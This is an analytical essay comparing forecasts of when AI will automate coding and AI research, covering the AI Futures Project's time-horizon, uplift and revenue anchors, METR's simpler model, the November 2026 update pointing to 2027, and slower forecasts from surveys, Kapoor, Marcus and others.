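The effective compute needed for an Automated Coder is one of the hardest values to set. The group first derived it from METR's time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons why the group stopped relying on this method. The group does not know what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier.

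The second problem, that the doubling time may change, is more serious. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings needed to reach a horizon of one year of work take 25 months, ending in May 2028. If each takes 10% more time, they take 57 months, ending in January 2031. A date in 2027 would require each doubling to take about 16% less time than the one before. We can't tell from past horizons which of these is right, because several growth curves fit them equally well.

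In the full model, changing the parameter that controls this can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its author, Thomas Kwa, thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value, and recommends more direct measures such as uplift.

### Uplift and revenue as anchors

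Kokotajlo and his co-authors now prefer coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to programmers' speed, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. If the excess doubles every *T* months, the time to an Automated Coder is

$$T\times\log_2\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The excess (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. The table changes one of his estimates at a time.

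| Estimate changed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the high end of a METR study | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone, the full model's median | September 2028 |

Changing the threshold from 20 to 32 moves the date by only four months, so the choice of threshold matters much less with this anchor. The uncertainty is instead about present uplift and how fast it grows, which are harder to measure than time horizons.

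The growth rate comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because the second survey came after Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo uses five months in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower.

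They argue that staff exaggeration would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had increased. That is true if staff always overstate the excess over 1 by the same factor. But if they overstate their whole speed by a constant 20%, true uplift would have gone from 1.04 to 3.3, and the excess would have grown 56-fold instead of twelvefold. The correction makes growth faster in this example, but more generally, a small error can greatly change the growth rate when the starting value is so close to 1.

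The revenue anchor is simpler. Revenue at the leading AI company has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the model extends that trend to the revenue the forecaster expects a company with an Automated Coder to have. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group assumed growth would soon slow to five- to sevenfold a year.

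All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the parameters for all three and all three feed into the same simulation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously leaned towards dates they already believed, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

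### METR's simpler model

Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so it is a check on that model's complexity more than an independent forecast. Two equations do most of the work:

$$S'=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CS-\ln E)}}$$

*S* is the efficiency of the software and *S′* is how fast it grows. *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks that remain, so the labour on each is *L*/(1 − *f*). *E* is the effective compute at which AI has automated half the tasks. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set the returns to labour and computing power, *β* sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *v* sets how quickly extra effective compute turns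 into automation.

Suppose AI had automated half of AI research, the top of METR's range, by January 2026. Reaching 99% would then require the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by 4.6/*v*, where METR's range for 1/*v* is 1.5 to 4.2. METR assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, which raises its logarithm by about 2.6 a year. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years, ending between autumn 2028 and mid-2033.

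The full simulation adds the speed-up from automation and a slowdown in computing power after 2029, and it draws the starting share from a range of 25 to 50%. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. To be cautious, Kwa assumed that AI never automates the last of the work, that the remaining tasks limit everything else, and that better research taste gives no separate boost.

The threshold problem remains in *v*. Forecasters have no agreed way to estimate how much more effective compute it takes to get from an AI that does half the research to one that does nearly all of it, and the result depends heavily on that number. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and could not test it against past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

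Kwa nonetheless thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his simulations, later dates require both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty. This result is useful for understanding this family of models, but it will do little to persuade anyone who doubts that AI research divides into tasks AI will take over one by one.

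### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of its contributors summarises the scenario as AI passing human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario's authors had later median dates, which have moved a good deal since.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
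|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, slightly stronger than an Automated Coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | Faster horizon growth and a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New anchors |
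| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later, mostly because of modelling changes, which it judged had altered its views more than the year's new evidence had. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the project assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Newspapers reported the revision as a delay to the end of the world, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

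New data had more influence in April 2026, though judgement also played a part. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's newer task suite, added three recent models and shortened its estimate of the doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to four and cut his threshold from three years of work to one.

A straight-line calculation gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, horizons would take 68 months to reach three years of work at the old doubling time. The new doubling time and threshold together cut this to 43 months. The lower threshold accounts for six to nine of the 25 months saved, depending on which change one makes first, and the shorter doubling time accounts for the rest. METR's change of suite shortened the doubling time by about a fifth without any new models, so the shorter doubling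 time is only partly new evidence about AI.

In August the authors changed the anchors and began to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing it down. Some of the difference between the August medians and earlier ones could come from the new assumption.

The authors disagreed widely in August, although they used the same model and had largely the same evidence. Lifland's median was 26 months later than Kokotajlo's because he used different parameters and then added time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated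 Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### The November update

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues wrote that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

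They used several methods, which mostly agree.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growing uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
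| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last method, the group calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its past rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The group discarded the runs that did not match, and the median date in the remaining runs was February 2027. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because the runs that fit both figures tend to grow more slowly.

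If a model assigns an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation is wrong. Suppose METR would report this much acceleration 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. METR's report would then raise a 4% prior that the acceleration is real to only 25%. If the false-report rate were 2% instead of 10%, the prior would rise to 63%. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate in effect treats that estimate as correct, so the resulting date is best read as conditional on METR being right.

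The forecast moved later in December 2025 because of an assumption that AI would help research relatively little before it could do all the coding. METR's figure contradicts that assumption, so much of the November update may undo an earlier modelling choice. The group looked for other errors in its model but could not reach a firm conclusion.

The new methods also need their own threshold, which is the research taste of the best human researchers. In the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites, found Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers. METR's staff, by contrast, did not find any of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. The reliability of a curve for research taste depends on the tests behind it,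 and these two results suggest different levels of progress.

### Whether the speed-up is believable

METR's February model allows a check on the 1.7. At the midpoint of Kwa's assumptions, *α* is about 0.21, so doubling everyone's labour makes research only about 16% faster. Research 1.7 times as fast would need about 12 times the labour, equivalent to AI doing 92% of the work. Anthropic's staff also gave a figure of 12 in informal polls, though this may be a coincidence, so their answers are consistent with METR's estimate. If the polls are badly inflated, however, there is reason to doubt that AI labour explains the acceleration.

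Tadepalli, who had earlier largely confirmed METR's findings, takes that view in a reply of 22 November. He had shown that a sevenfold increase in researchers' speed would be enough to explain a 1.6-fold acceleration. He then calculated that, with such an increase, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models. He doubts that its researchers would agree with either comparison.

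OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply people work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be somewhat higher, because the question leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave and OpenAI's staff may use AI differently from Anthropic's.

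Much of the remaining acceleration could come from faster growth in computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power for training. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power for experiments. If experimental computing power grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That would reduce the factor left to explain from METR's 1.9 to about 1.5.

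Google DeepMind's recovery also fits poorly with the 2027 forecast. If a company's unreleased models determine how fast it advances, a company with weaker ones should fall further behind, yet DeepMind's latest models have caught up on public benchmarks. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models. The catch-up is modest evidence that AI assistance has not decided the race so far, but we can infer little from it about a loop that might begin next year.

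These objections make February 2027 look too early as a median, but 2027 is still possible. The extrapolation of research taste requires the recent pace to continue for another year, without further acceleration. If extra computing power caused much of the recent progress, the company has to keep adding computing power at the same rate to sustain that pace.

### Slower forecasts

Other forecasters expect these milestones later, though many of their dates are for different events.

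| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but something close to it likely by the end of 2028 |
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | By December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
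| GATE, with its median settings | By December 2025 | AGI | 2034 |
| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Full automation of human labour | 2116 |

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, largely accepts METR's evidence but thinks an SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. Because small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates, he advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they happen later.

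Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine the estimates of many people, who can revise them at any time. Their combined date for AGI was 2030. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone than AGI, was close to that, at late 2029, while Lifland's was mid-2032. But eleven months later, Lifland expected an SAR in 2027.

The AI Impacts survey has the broadest expertise, but its respondents answered before reasoning models existed and before METR had published a time horizon. The AI Futures Project also notes that respondents gave very different answers when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year matching a given probability. Respondents with settled views would have given consistent answers to the two questions.

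Sayash Kapoor disagrees mainly about the effects of capable AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower work of adopting them. An SAR in 2027 would count heavily against some of their expectations, but it would not by itself show that hospitals or courts can change in a year or two.

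Gary Marcus rejects the scenario itself. According to The Independent, he compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller and called its story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". The remark doesn't address any of the forecast's numbers. His complaint that AI systems remain unreliable is a better argument, because a forecaster who requires 99% reliability has no trend from which to extrapolate a date.

The people who worry most about AI have moved closer to the fast forecasts, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of them still expect the most extreme dangers in a few years, not within months. The article describes a small circle of organisations whose members know one another, and many of them revised their views after reading the same redacted report. Their revisions in the same fortnight are therefore much weaker evidence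 than the same number of separate investigations would be.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Some of the spread in dates comes from differing definitions. The survey's date of 2116 refers to every human occupation, while the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 refers to research inside one company. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, describing it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research considered this unlikely, but first had to work out from that description what would count. Even an SAR might not fit the description, because it only has to excel at AI research.

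Forecasts also differ because they assume different conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance of an SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 30% chance that somebody does slow it enough to prevent one. The unconditional chance is then about 39%. The forecaster could truthfully call an SAR by then likely or unlikely, depending on whether the question assumes no slowdown. Forecasting platforms usually ask what will happen, whereas the AI Futures Project forecasts what is technically feasible.

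The remaining disagreement is over the premises. Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Naam rejects premise 2 because benchmark gains carry over poorly to OpenAI's and Google's own work. On premise 3, Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether AI itself caused the recent acceleration and will therefore add to it. On premise 4, Tadepalli notes that METR's report contains no evidence about whether an SAR would soon master other fields, and Kapoor's argument about adoption applies here too. Even people who share a model disagree on premise 5, and Kokotajlo changed his own threshold from three years to one.

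Premise 3 seems to matter most in choosing between 2027 and about 2032, since both the AI Futures Project and METR's simpler model assume that AI will automate nearly all AI research. Premise 4 matters more in choosing between the early 2030s and the middle of the century.

Conditional questions can separate these disputes. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027. Forecasters who give a low probability doubt the feedback loop even after granting the milestone. If they give a high probability but still expect a late date, they must doubt that AI will reach the milestone soon.
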